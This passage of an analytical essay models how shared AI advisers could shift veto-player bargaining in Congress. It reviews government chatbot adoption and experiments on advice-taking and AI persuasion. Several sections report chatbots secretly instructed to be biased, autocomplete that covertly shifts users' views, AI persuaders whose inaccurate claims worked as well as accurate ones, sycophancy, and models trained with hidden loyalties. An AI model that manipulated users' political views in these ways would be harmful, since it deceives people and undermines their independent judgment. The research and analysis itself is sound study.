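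The advice also draws the chambers towards each other, which usually enlarges the set of policies they can agree on. An example with the status quo at (0, 0) shows both effects. The House's yolk has its centre at (−1.8, 2.4) and the Senate's at (1.8, 2.4), so each centre is 3 units from the status quo. Both yolks have a radius of 0.5. An AI system recommends (0, 3.32), chosen to keep each centre 3 units from the status quo at w = 0.5. The last column gives the area where the two chambers' bounds overlap. Every policy that both would pass must lie in this overlap.

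| Case | Distance between centres | Radius of each yolk | Bound for each chamber | Area of overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the advice | 3.6 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 22.5 |
| More cohesive chambers only | 3.6 | 0.25 | 3.5 | 14.4 |
| Closer chambers only | 1.8 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 36.0 |
| Both | 1.8 | 0.25 | 3.5 | 26.0 |

Here convergence between the chambers has a larger effect than cohesion within them, so the area grows by about a sixth. It would have grown by 60 per cent if the chambers had been individuals with a fixed margin around them. When the chambers already agree, they cannot converge further, and greater cohesion within them shrinks the area. For two chambers centred on the same point, 3 units from the status quo, the area would fall from 50.3 to 38.5 if their centre stayed at that distance.

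Pérez-Liñán and Rodríguez-Raga (2009), in *Veto players in presidential regimes*, note that greater distance among legislators has two opposing effects. It enlarges the yolk, which makes change easier under simple majority, but it also makes the status quo more likely to lie in the core of the whole system, which makes change harder. They see no clear prediction about which effect prevails. In their computer model of presidential systems, the impact of most institutions depended on the main players' positions.

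### When a chamber needs more than a simple majority

Cohesion has the opposite effect when a bill needs a supermajority, a fixed share of the votes above one half. The best-known example is the filibuster in the US Senate. A senator could hold up a bill by refusing to let debate end, and under the rule introduced in 1975, ending debate took three-fifths of the Senate, or 60 votes. Tsebelis therefore classes the Senate as a supermajority institution whatever its formal rule for passing bills. He puts the blocking minority at 40 senators, but it is 41, because 40 opponents leave 60 votes for ending debate.

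If 100 senators are spread evenly along a scale from 0 to 10 and a bill needs 60 votes, a bill that raises policy needs the 60 senators at the upper end. The least willing of these is the 41st from the bottom, at 4.04. A bill that lowers policy needs the 60 at the lower end, and the least willing is the 60th, at 5.96. These two senators are the pivots, the members whose votes decide whether a supermajority forms. The Senate cannot change any status quo between them. At 5, for instance, 50 senators want more and 50 want less, so neither side has 60. Under simple majority the pivots are the 50th and 51st senators, who are 0.1 apart.

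Now an AI system recommends 5, and every senator gives that recommendation a weight of 0.5. The centre of the Senate stays where it was, but the distance between the 60-vote pivots falls from 1.92 to 0.96, and policies between 4.04 and 4.52 or between 5.48 and 5.96 become open to change. The winset also grows. If the status quo is 3, the 41st senator accepts anything up to 5.08 before the advice and up to 6.04 after it. A simple majority would accept anything up to about 7 with or without the advice.

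Tsebelis measures q-cohesion, where q is the number of votes required, by the distance between the median and the pivot. A smaller distance means higher q-cohesion and a larger supermajority winset. With several issues, he replaces the pivot with a point on the line from the status quo to the centre of the yolk. He shows that, under certain conditions, the winset fits inside a circle centred on that point and passing through the status quo. He also notes that a supermajority winset may be empty, while a simple majority's almost never is.

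A chamber can in effect require a supermajority even if its written rules do not. The European Parliament needs an absolute majority of all its members for some amendments, which amounts to two-thirds of those voting if a quarter of the members are absent. A party that opposes everything has the same effect. If a parliament has six equal parties, a majority takes four, and one party always votes no, then four of the other five must agree. In legislatures like these, advice that makes the members more alike would tend to make policy easier to change, even though the written rule is a simple majority.

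### Vetoes, overrides and gridlock

The US Congress can also pass a law over the President's veto if two-thirds of each house vote to override it. *Veto Games* (Miller 2000) models this as a sequence in which the legislature passes a bill, the President signs or vetoes it, and the legislature sustains or overrides the veto. The outcome depends on the override pivot, the member whose vote completes the two-thirds majority. For a given override threshold, the distance between the pivots on either side of the median grows with the spread of the members' ideal points. The legislature gets its favourite bill more often when the pivot is close to the median.

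In this example, the 100 senators are the whole legislature, the status quo is 2, and the President's ideal point is 1. The median legislator wants a policy of about 5. An override needs 67 votes, so the pivot for an increase is the 34th senator, at 3.33, who is slightly closer to 2 than to 5. A legislature that passed its favourite bill without anticipating the veto would therefore fail to override it. If the legislators give weight w to advice to adopt 5, the pivot prefers 5 to the status quo once w exceeds 0.1, and the legislature can override the veto even though the President's position hasn't changed. A legislature that had planned for the veto would have gained less from the advice, because it could already have passed a bill just below 4.67.

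Keith Krehbiel combines the two kinds of pivot in *Pivotal Politics* (1998), a theory of American lawmaking. The median legislator proposes a bill, opponents may filibuster it, the President may veto it, and Congress may override the veto. The gridlock interval contains every policy that this process cannot change. According to lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare, the model implies that legislative output depends on the width of this interval and that moderate policies are hard to change.

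With the President at 1, an increase must satisfy the 34th senator and a cut must satisfy the 60th, so the gridlock interval runs from 3.33 to 5.96. A President at 5 would agree with the median legislator and could not cause deadlock, but the filibuster would still produce an interval from 4.04 to 5.96. Krehbiel can therefore argue that gridlock is normal even when one party controls both branches, and that divided government makes little difference to how much legislation passes. Tsebelis also uses the filibuster to explain David Mayhew's finding that important laws were about as common under divided as under unified government.

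The model implies that when officeholders share an adviser, the legislators near the pivots matter more than an extreme President. If everyone gives a recommendation of 5 a weight of 0.5, the interval for a President who starts at 1 narrows from 2.63 to 1.31. It narrows by the same amount if only the President ignores the advice, because an override does not need the President's consent. If only the President listens, nothing changes until the weight passes 0.58, when the President's position reaches that of the 34th senator.

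### The net effect when everyone listens equally

Equal advice is still equivalent to a more distant status quo when the veto player is a chamber, whatever its voting rule. So if the status quo differs from the recommendation, the recommendation passes when the weight on the advice is close enough to 1, whether the rule requires a simple majority, 60 votes, 67 votes or unanimity.

As with the levy, a status quo close to the recommendation is the hardest to change. When the system recommends 5 to the Senate with the 60-vote rule, a status quo of 4.5 becomes changeable at a weight of 0.48, while one of 4.9 requires 0.90. Cohesion still has its narrowing effect. A single chamber that votes by simple majority on two issues could probably have changed the status quo before any advice. Near-complete deference centres its winset on the recommendation and removes the scattered alternatives that different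 majorities might have reached.

### When only some members listen

It is less likely that 100 senators will all give the advice the same weight than that three veto players will, and unequal weights can reverse the result. In the next table, the 60-vote rule applies and the system recommends 10. Senators who listen give the advice a weight of 0.5, and the others ignore it. The pivots are again the 41st and 60th senators from the bottom, counted after the advice.

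| Who listens | Lower pivot | Upper pivot | Length of locked interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4.04 | 5.96 | 1.92 |
| All 100 senators | 7.02 | 7.98 | 0.96 |
| Every second senator | 6.06 | 7.27 | 1.21 |
| The lower 50 | 6.36 | 6.97 | 0.61 |
| The upper 50 | 4.04 | 7.98 | 3.94 |

The last three rows have the same number of listeners and the same average weight. When the lower half listens, those senators move in among their colleagues, and the locked interval becomes shorter than if everyone had listened. When only the upper half listens, the Senate splits into two groups and the interval doubles. Before the advice, 60 senators would have agreed to lower a status quo of 7, but now it stays in place. If senators took up an AI system along party lines, and it recommended what its users' party already favoured, the effect would resemble the last row.

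Uneven uptake between the two houses also matters. Miller points out that when the houses vote separately on an override, the more extreme of their two pivots is decisive. If senators converge and representatives do not, the Senate's pivot may move towards the median without making any more overrides possible.

Stronger advice does not overcome a large enough group of senators who ignore it. If the 41 lowest senators ignore the recommendation of 10 and the other 59 adopt it completely, a majority prefers 10 and can pass it under simple majority rule. Under the 60-vote rule, every status quo between 4.04 and 10 remains in force because the 41st senator is still at 4.04.

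## Do officeholders in different branches use the same AI systems?

The examples so far assumed that every veto player had the same adviser. In the United States in late 2026, the House, the Senate and the executive agencies use products from many of the same companies. There is less evidence that members of Congress or the President ask these products what policy to adopt. The President has reportedly asked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, for advice, but neither chamber is known to have cleared Grok for official work.

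### The one-dollar offers

In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for federal agencies, announced an agreement for Anthropic's Claude models. Each participating agency in the executive, legislative and judicial branches could use Claude for up to a year for one dollar. Anthropic's *Offering expanded Claude access across all three branches of the U.S. government* (2025) lists two products, Claude for Enterprise and Claude for Government. The second meets the federal security standard for sensitive but unclassified work. The GSA signed agreements for OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise and Google's Gemini in the same month, according to *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank. OpenAI's one-dollar offer went only to executive agencies.

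The Claude agreement came close to offering the whole government one AI adviser, but each branch still had to buy it separately. Executive agencies could do so through the GSA's catalogue, while Congress and the courts had to approve it themselves and use their own contracts. Axios' *Microsoft Copilot AI lands in the House* (2025) reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson's office believed the one-dollar offers applied to Congress. When the Senate approved three chatbots in March 2026, however, FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data* could not establish whether the discounts covered them.

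### Congress

The House began with 40 ChatGPT Plus licences, which its administrators gave to interested offices in April 2023, the Washington Examiner reported. The Senate allowed ChatGPT and two competing products that year, but only for research and with non-sensitive data.

The House and Senate lists of approved tools are now longer and nearly the same. Aubrey Wilson, who trains congressional staff at the nonprofit POPVOX Foundation, told Tews (2026) in *Can Congress Use AI?* that the House has approved ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot, and that the Senate has approved all of these except Claude. Under the Senate memo, which 404 Media's *Here's the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot for Use* reproduces in full, every employee can use Copilot Chat and will receive a free licence for either Gemini or ChatGPT. Two aides in the same Senate office may therefore choose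 different systems.

Approval of a tool does not show how many people use it. The House bought 6,000 Copilot licences in 2025. By the end of that year 150 Member offices had some, and every office became eligible in January, according to a hearing record (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). About half the licences were in use by August 2026, according to The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026). The House also released a secure chatbot to all its staff in June, according to the Chief Administrative Officer's *Semiannual Report* (2026), which does not name the company behind it.

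House offices also buy AI tools from their own budgets, mostly ChatGPT. POPVOX, a civic technology company, searched the House's published accounts from January 2025 to March 2026 and identified about $157,000 in these purchases. OpenAI received 72 per cent of it, Anthropic about 9 per cent, and xAI a single payment of $300. Excluding transcription and editing tools, OpenAI's share is 88 per cent. Spending in the first quarter of 2026 was 3.5 times as high as a year earlier. These figures leave out Copilot licences that the House buys centrally, and the accounts do not show whether offices that pay for Google's office software use Gemini. POPVOX found no such purchases in the Senate's accounts, but cautions that the format of those accounts may hide them.

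Evidence about everyday AI use comes mainly from interviews, and the people interviewed may not be typical. One aide told the Washington Examiner in 2025 that about two-thirds of the staffers he had worked with used ChatGPT daily. The Washington Post spoke to more than two dozen lawmakers and staffers, some of whom used AI for much of their work and some hardly at all. Wilson has met staff who have never opened a chatbot, and members who forbid their offices to use one.

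### The President and the agencies

In October 2026 two senior House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, asked the White House to preserve its exchanges with chatbots and to brief them on the President's use of AI. Their letter cites press reports that Donald Trump spent hours with Grok during a meeting with Musk in December 2025, and asked it how Venezuelans would respond if US forces captured President Nicolás Maduro. Grok reportedly answered that many would welcome his fall. US forces seized Maduro weeks later, but The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026) notes that no evidence has emerged that the chatbot determined the operation.

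If the reports are right, Trump, a veto player, personally took advice from Grok about a military operation. But the absorption rule applies to decisions that need several players' consent, and the reports don't show Trump consulting Grok about whether to sign a bill.

Federal agencies use AI widely. By the administration's count, 41 departments and agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in 2025, according to *The Live, Dangerous, Lopsided Experiment of AI in Government* (2026), a newsletter from the Revolving Door Project, which is highly critical of the administration. The count covers every kind of AI, not only chatbots, and it is incomplete. The FBI listed 50 uses, but its chief AI officer told a conference that it had 139. The newsletter also reports a Pentagon claim that nearly half of its employees routinely use AI.

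Agencies do not all use the same AI products. The health department, the Treasury and the federal personnel office use Grok to varying degrees, according to FedScoop's *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, and the agriculture department is sponsoring xAI's application for a higher security clearance. ExecutiveGov reported in June 2026 that OpenAI planned to add ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, the next month. Tsebelis does not count agencies as veto players, so these differences matter mainly for the advice that reaches the President through officials.

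### Judges and other countries

There is less evidence of a common AI system in the federal courts than in the other branches. The courts' interim guidance of July 2025 permits AI tools, warns judges against letting them decide cases, and encourages individual courts to set their own policies. In two 2024 opinions, Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, described asking chatbots about the ordinary meaning of words, and in one case he consulted ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In 2025 two district judges withdrew faulty rulings and told the Senate Judiciary Committee's chairman that an intern in one office had used ChatGPT and a law clerk in the other had used Perplexity, an AI search service.

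None of this shows a court sharing an AI adviser with other branches while acting as a veto player. Newsom asked about an insurance contract and a sentencing guideline, not the constitution.

Officeholders elsewhere have also used AI systems. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper *Dagens industri* in August 2025 that he often used ChatGPT and the French service Le Chat for a second opinion. In Britain, *New Scientist* used freedom of information law to obtain the ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, who had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. In 2023, a judge in Cartagena, Colombia, included ChatGPT's answers in a ruling on whether an insurer had to pay for an autistic child's therapy.

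Kristersson is the most relevant of the three because he led one of the parties in a coalition government, and each of those parties is a veto player. The earlier examples would apply only if his partners consulted the same systems. Parliaments in India, Italy and Brazil also use AI, but Northeastern University describes them using it to transcribe and translate proceedings and to search records, which doesn't give legislators advice about what to support.

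### What counts as the same system

A Foundation for American Innovation commentary argues that offices in every branch draw on the same handful of models, so a few companies could gain power by nudging the answers in a direction they prefer. If a staffer asks for policy options, the model has to list one first. If a member asks for evidence, the model selects which facts to present. These choices may steer even a reader who later rewrites the whole memo. The commentary's main concern is hidden loyalty, meaning that somebody has trained a model to favour a particular actor, and it calls for an evaluator outside the executive branch.

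The record of approvals and purchases supports the claim that officeholders in Congress and the agencies choose among a handful of models, but they do not necessarily share one adviser.

| System | House | Senate | Executive branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Approved; most of offices' own AI spending | Approved; free licence on request | GSA agreement; planned for the Pentagon's platform |
| Copilot | Approved; 6,000 licences | Approved; free to all employees | Offered to agencies |
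| Gemini | Approved | Approved; free licence on request | GSA agreement |
| Claude | Approved | Not approved | GSA agreement; President ordered agencies to stop using it in 2026 |
| Grok | No known approval; $300 of office spending | Not approved | In use at several agencies; reportedly used by the President |

ChatGPT is the best candidate for a shared system, and Grok, the one that the President reportedly consulted, is among the worst.

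Two people who both use ChatGPT may get answers from different models. A company usually offers several versions of its model at once and replaces them every few months, and a government edition may lag behind the public one. Conversely, an aide using Copilot and another using ChatGPT may get answers from the same model, because Copilot has relied largely on OpenAI's models.

Another source of difference is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's question. Either the company or the customer can write it, and it can change what a user gets from the same model. The House's Copilot refuses to write criticism of parties or politicians, which The Washington Post describes as a guardrail built into the system. A House office that pays for its own chatbot subscription may not face the same restriction.

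The House and Senate both use Copilot, but their versions differ in their access to users' documents. The Decoder reported that the House version can connect to a user's emails and stored files. The Senate version cannot search emails, shared folders or internal drives, and can use only what the user includes in the question. NPR's *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (2026) reports that the Senate has not authorised agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own.

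Because of these differences, two offices that share a model may still receive different recommendations. Experiments are needed to measure how much answers vary between models and between users of one model.

### Who asks the questions

Staff, who have no vote, use these systems most. The Washington Post found aides using chatbots to draft speeches, sort constituents' letters and write news releases. An aide to Representative Anna Paulina Luna pasted Claude's reply, including its time stamp, into the public summary of an amendment to a defence bill. Aides mostly do this kind of work after the member has taken a position, but other tasks come earlier and could affect that position. For example, one subcommittee used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and to help write the questions for them.

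Some members use chatbots themselves. Senator Tommy Tuberville talks to ChatGPT about Medicare and Medicaid on long drives and compares it to talking to an expert. Representative Mike Flood, while working on a housing bill, asked a chatbot where private equity firms were buying family homes. Senator Elizabeth Warren looks up demographic information. Luna prefers Grok, though her aide uses Claude. Representative Cleo Fields does not use AI at all, although his press secretary does. Tuberville's conversations are closest to policy advice. The other members seem to have asked for facts. Facts can also change a position, but less directly than a recommendation can.

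Advice that passes through staff has less influence on the veto player. In the levy example, the House wants 2 per cent, the levy stands at 4, and the AI system recommends 7. Suppose the House's staff start from the House's position and give the recommendation a weight of 0.5, so their memo proposes 4.5 per cent. If the House then gives the memo a weight of 0.5, its ideal rate rises to 3.25. The House has in effect given the AI system a weight of 0.25, the product of the two weights, which is below the 0.4 at which the players could first agree on a rise. If the two weights were equal, each would have to be about 0.63 to reach 0.4.

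House guidance would not prevent this indirect influence. It forbids staff to let a chatbot finalise legislation or make personnel decisions, but it allows AI to help draft a bill. The prohibitions that The Washington Post lists do not restrict what a member may ask or how closely the member may follow the answer. Most staff told the newspaper that they did not know the rules.

### Pressures towards separate systems

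Each branch buys its own technology, and within Congress the House and Senate buy separately, through approval processes with different speeds and standards. Wilson (2026), in *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch's Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*, told House appropriators that authorising a new tool often takes more than a year and that some applications never receive a formal response. Since October 2025, the Senate has assessed tools under a separate framework, with one tier for non-sensitive data and another for official data. Neither chamber publishes its list of approved tools. Slow approval can keep the chambers on different products, but it also favours large companies whose products both chambers already use.

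The dispute between Anthropic and the Trump administration widened the differences between the AI systems the branches use. In February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to lift its restrictions on using them for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge blocked the order in March while the case continued. The order applied only to the executive branch, and Claude remained on the House's approved list that summer. The Senate left Claude off its list in March, during the dispute, as WDBO noted. The Senate's memo contains no explanation, so it is unclear whether the dispute was the cause. The episode shows that a president can remove a system from the agencies without removing it from Congress. It also left Anthropic, which had offered one product to all three branches in 2025,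 without a clear way to supply all of them.

Congress is also considering systems of its own. The Committee on House Administration's *Chairwoman Bice Requests Funding for House AI Agent* (2026) reports that Stephanie Bice, who chairs the committee's modernisation subcommittee, asked in July 2026 for money to develop "Mia", an agent connected to data sources throughout the House. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (2026) reports that the Library of Congress wanted an extra $5.4 million for an AI platform for the Congressional Research Service, which prepares briefings for both chambers. That platform could bring the House and the Senate closer together while separating both from the White House.

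Branches with separate platforms can still use the same models. The House can already try out models through Bedrock, an Amazon service that offers models from several companies. Wilson urged the appropriators not to pay for custom models, because commercial ones improve faster than government contracts can keep up with. If Congress took that advice, its systems would differ from the agencies' mainly in their instructions and documents.

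The most ambitious proposal is a system for the president alone. In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, expects future presidents to want one because company executives and the president's subordinates increasingly use AI to make decisions. DiNapoli was responding to the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who had imagined a "TrumpGPT" that officials throughout the executive branch would consult to learn what the president would want. In the terms of the earlier examples, its recommendation would be the president's ideal point, so it could move officials towards the president but not the president towards anyone else.

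DiNapoli's version sends information in the other direction, up to a single adviser in the Oval Office. The president would use one interface to several agents, each working on separate classified and unclassified data. Developers might divide the agents by department, such as State, Defense and Treasury, or by task, such as briefing and legal analysis. Keeping their data separate would stop one agent's invented fact from spreading to the others and make it easier to identify which agent made a mistake.

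DiNapoli argues that a president cannot simply ask a commercial chatbot for strategic advice, because of the risk of leaks and malware. If the reports about Grok are accurate, Trump had done roughly that a month before the article appeared. A dedicated presidential model would have information that members of Congress lack, so it could give different recommendations from the commercial model they use, even if developers built it on that model. DiNapoli also warns that sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with their users, could turn the presidential model into an echo chamber. In that case, the president's position would stay roughly the same.

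Most existing restrictions on government AI come from executive orders and agency directives, which do not legally bind the president. The Constitution may limit how a president can use AI in deciding whether to veto a bill. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel has concluded that only the president may decide whether to approve a bill and cannot delegate that decision. DiNapoli asks whether a president who routinely deferred to a model would be abdicating this responsibility, but leaves the question open. A president who signed or vetoed every bill as the model recommended would still formally be making the decision.

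## How far does AI advice move people towards one position?

In the levy example, the veto players could agree on a rise only after the House had moved more than 0.4 of the way to the adviser's position. Psychologists call the share of the distance a person moves towards an adviser's position the "weight of advice", and have measured it since the 1990s. Most of their experiments used human advisers and questions with a correct answer. More recent experiments have tested advice from algorithms and chatbots, and others have measured how much conversations with chatbots change political opinions.

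### How psychologists measure it

In a judge-adviser experiment, a participant estimates a number, such as the distance between two cities. The participant then sees an adviser's estimate and may revise the first answer. The weight of advice is

(final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate).

This is the same quantity as w. If the House wants a levy of 2 per cent and the system recommends 7, the two are 5 points apart. If the House then ends up wanting 4, it has moved 2 of those 5 points, so the weight is 2/5, or 0.4.

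*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI tools in pathology, describes some awkward properties of the measure. It is undefined when the initial estimate equals the advice, and negative when someone moves away from the advice. At a weight of −0.2, the House would want a levy of 1 per cent and would be further from the Senate and the President than before.

The best summary of the older experiments is a meta-analysis by Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*. It combined 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. Their search for published papers ended in 2020, before chatbots like ChatGPT existed. Participants moved 32 per cent of the way to the adviser's position when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37 per cent when it was neutral, and 48 per cent when it suggested expertise. The participants' age, gender and culture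 made no difference.

Bailey and colleagues point out that averaging two independent estimates usually improves accuracy, so giving advice a weight of 0.5 would generally be sensible. People typically move only about 30 per cent of the way towards the advice, because they trust their own judgement more than other people's. In one experiment in *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, the weight was 0.24. Participants followed advice more closely when they were less confident in their own estimate or trusted the adviser more. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, participants favoured their own judgement with every type of adviser, even though they knew how accurate they and their advisers were.

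In experiments, people sometimes relied on algorithms less than on humans and sometimes more. Many of these experiments offered only two answers, so participants could either keep their original answer or switch. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants decided whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, and then saw an AI system's answer. They switched in about 33 per cent of the trials where its answer differed from theirs.

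A switching rate of one-third and a weight of one-third give the same average but can lead to different decisions. A House that always moved a third of the way from 2 to 7 per cent would want 3.67 per cent and would reject every rise in the levy. If it instead adopted the recommendation completely one time in three, it would accept a rise on those occasions. Average weights therefore cannot show how often a particular veto player would cross the threshold.

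### Chatbots in place of human advisers

In Liu and Sinchaisri's *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 people on a university course played city managers and forecast figures such as how many people would apply for a municipal grant. Each participant made a forecast, saw a recommendation and then made a final forecast. The recommendation was labelled as coming from a personal AI assistant, the city's own AI system ("enterprise AI") or a human expert. The researchers had written all the recommendations in advance, so the experiment measured how people respond to the label, not to a working chatbot.

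The weights depend on how they are calculated. Averaged over participants, they were 0.41 for the personal assistant, 0.38 for the city's system and 0.44 for the human expert. When Liu and Sinchaisri fitted one weight to all the forecasts with each label, they got 0.55, 0.65 and 0.55. The fitted weights give more influence to forecasts that were far from the recommendation. If one participant moves 2 units towards advice 10 units away, and another moves 60 units towards advice 100 units away, their average weight is 0.4, but the fitted weight is about 0.6.

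The gap between the two sets of figures suggests that participants moved a larger share of the way towards advice that was further from their own forecast. If officeholders did the same, the House, which starts furthest from the recommendation, would move by a larger share than the Senate or the President. Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, found a more complicated pattern among students who estimated how much of a news article a human had written and then received advice. When the advice was further from their own estimate, students were more likely to act on it, but those who did moved a smaller share of the way. The students also relied more on ChatGPT than on other students.

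People's preferences between advisers are a poor guide to how much the advice influences them. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis that found a strong "human superiority effect", but *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025) reports that people follow chatbots' advice on personal matters. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants liked the chatbot's advice better than a human's, but neither kind changed how much they gave to charity. People may therefore give advice almost no weight even when they think well of the adviser.

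#### Competing advisers

Officeholders hear from staff, party leaders and lobbyists as well as chatbots. When Liu and Sinchaisri's participants saw recommendations from both AI systems, the fitted weights were 0.35 on their own forecast, 0.37 on the city's system and 0.28 on the personal assistant. Suppose these weights applied to the House, with its staff in place of the city's system and a chatbot in place of the personal assistant. If the staff recommended the House's present position of 2 per cent and the chatbot recommended 7, the House's ideal rate would rise to only 3.4. If both recommended 7, it would rise to 5.25.

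Liu and Sinchaisri also argue that other advisers can plan around a chatbot, because anyone can ask it the same question and see roughly what it will recommend. An adviser who wants the decision maker to reach a certain position can then recommend something on the opposite side of that position from the chatbot. For example, if the staff want the House to settle at 3 per cent, they would recommend about 0.9. But if the House does not consult the chatbot and gives its staff a weight of 0.65, its ideal rate falls to about 1.3 instead.

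The researchers tested a simple version of the strategy, in which the city's system erred by as much as the personal assistant but in the opposite direction. The average error in the final forecasts was 24.9, compared with 30.3 without the strategy, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

In ten rounds, participants had to type a code within a few seconds to see the chatbot's advice. They saw it in about half the rounds with a four-character code and about a quarter with a ten-character code. Twenty of the 69 participants never saw it in those rounds, and three saw it every time. If officeholders differed in similar ways, the equal weights in the earlier examples would be unlikely.

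### Experiments on political opinions

The weight people give to advice when making forecasts may not apply to policy positions, which, unlike forecasts, have no correct answer. Several experiments have tested political opinions directly, but most report how far people moved, not what share of the distance to the advised position they covered.

#### Opinions and budgets

In Fisher, Feng and colleagues' *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats talked to a version of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old. The researchers had secretly instructed it to be liberal, conservative or neutral. Participants did two tasks before and after the conversation. They gave their opinions on two little-known topics, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve, and they played a city mayor who divides money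 between education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans.

The biased models moved people in both tasks. On average, Democrats who talked to the conservative model cut education's share of the budget by 5.7 percentage points and welfare's by 2.7, and raised veterans' services by 5.5 and public safety by 3.0. Republicans who talked to the liberal model raised education by 5.0 points and cut public safety by 6.6. About half of the participants who talked to a biased model recognised the bias, but the model appeared to influence them just as much as it influenced the others.

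These results show that a chatbot can move people, but not that it brings them together. On topics that liberals usually support, the conservative model multiplied the odds of a conservative shift by about 4.2 for Democrats and 4.1 for Republicans, compared with the neutral model. The liberal model had similarly even effects on topics that conservatives usually support. On those same topics, the conservative model shifted Democrats but not Republicans, probably because Republicans already agreed. Only this last case looks like convergence, although the odds are a rough guide to how far people moved.

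If everyone moves by the same distance, the gaps between them stay the same, but policy can still change. Suppose advice raises every veto player's ideal levy by 2.5 points, so that the House wants 4.5 per cent, the Senate 7.5 and the President 10.5. The unanimity core is still 6 points long. With the levy at 4 per cent, the winset runs from 4 to 5, as it did when all three gave the recommendation of 7 a weight of 0.5, because the House wants 4.5 in both cases.

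#### Writing assistants

A chatbot can influence its users without arguing with them. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues in which people wrote short essays while an AI system suggested how to continue their sentences. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. One group wrote without help, one received suggestions that favoured testing, and one read the same arguments as a list before writing.

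In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, participants who received the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the system's position on a five-point scale. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30 per cent who accepted none of the suggested words. The suggestions had more influence than the list.

In the second experiment, the researchers measured the opinions of 1,097 participants weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The participants again moved towards the system's position, and warning them about the bias before or after they wrote made no difference. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three-quarters of those who received help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

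The weight implied by a shift of half a point depends on where a person started. If the suggestions stood for a position of 5, the end of the scale, the weight would be just under 0.25 for someone who began at 3 and just under 0.17 for someone who began at 2. These experiments are relevant to Congress because its staff mostly use chatbots for drafting. An aide who drafts a speech with an AI system could come to agree with it without having asked for its opinion. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before he turns to AI for help.

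#### Persuasion against experts

The largest of these studies is Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), which covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI system or a human who tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

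In the first two experiments, the AI systems raised agreement by an average of 13.9 points more than the control conversation. The humans did less well, although the researchers offered them cash prizes:

| Persuader | Effect compared with control (points) |
|---|---|
| AI systems | 13.9 |
| Members of the public | 4.7 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
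| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| Professional canvassers (third experiment) | 6.9 |

The AI systems' advantage came from the amount they wrote. Their replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation largely predicted how persuasive it was, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. An aide who asks for a two-line answer should therefore change their mind less than one who reads a long briefing.

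The AI systems in this experiment were trying to persuade, which an adviser normally is not, so the result is closer to an upper limit. If the persuader's position is 100, a person who starts at 50 and moves 13.9 points gives that position a weight of 0.28. A person who starts at 30 and moves the same distance gives it a weight of 0.20.

A fourth experiment tested behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or a professional canvasser. Compared with the control conversation, the AI raised donations by 21 pence and the canvassers raised them by 7 pence. In the charity experiment where advice had no effect, the chatbot acted as an adviser rather than a fundraiser, and the sum was larger, at £97. The different results may therefore reflect what the researchers asked the chatbot to do.

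### How long the movement lasts

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026. Among people who answered the main experiments' questions again five to ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The donation experiment had no detectable effect on a new decision about four and a half months later. Fisher and colleagues measured only immediate effects, as did Williams-Ceci and colleagues.

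For a person who began at 50, the remaining 1.9 points amount to a weight of 0.04, which would put the House's ideal levy at 2.2 per cent. A single conversation would matter only if the House voted soon afterwards.

Officeholders who use a chatbot every week may not give its effect time to fade. Suppose each conversation moves a person a share w of the remaining distance to the adviser's position, and a share r of the total movement survives until the next conversation. After many conversations, the movement just after each one settles at

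w / (1 − (1 − w)r)

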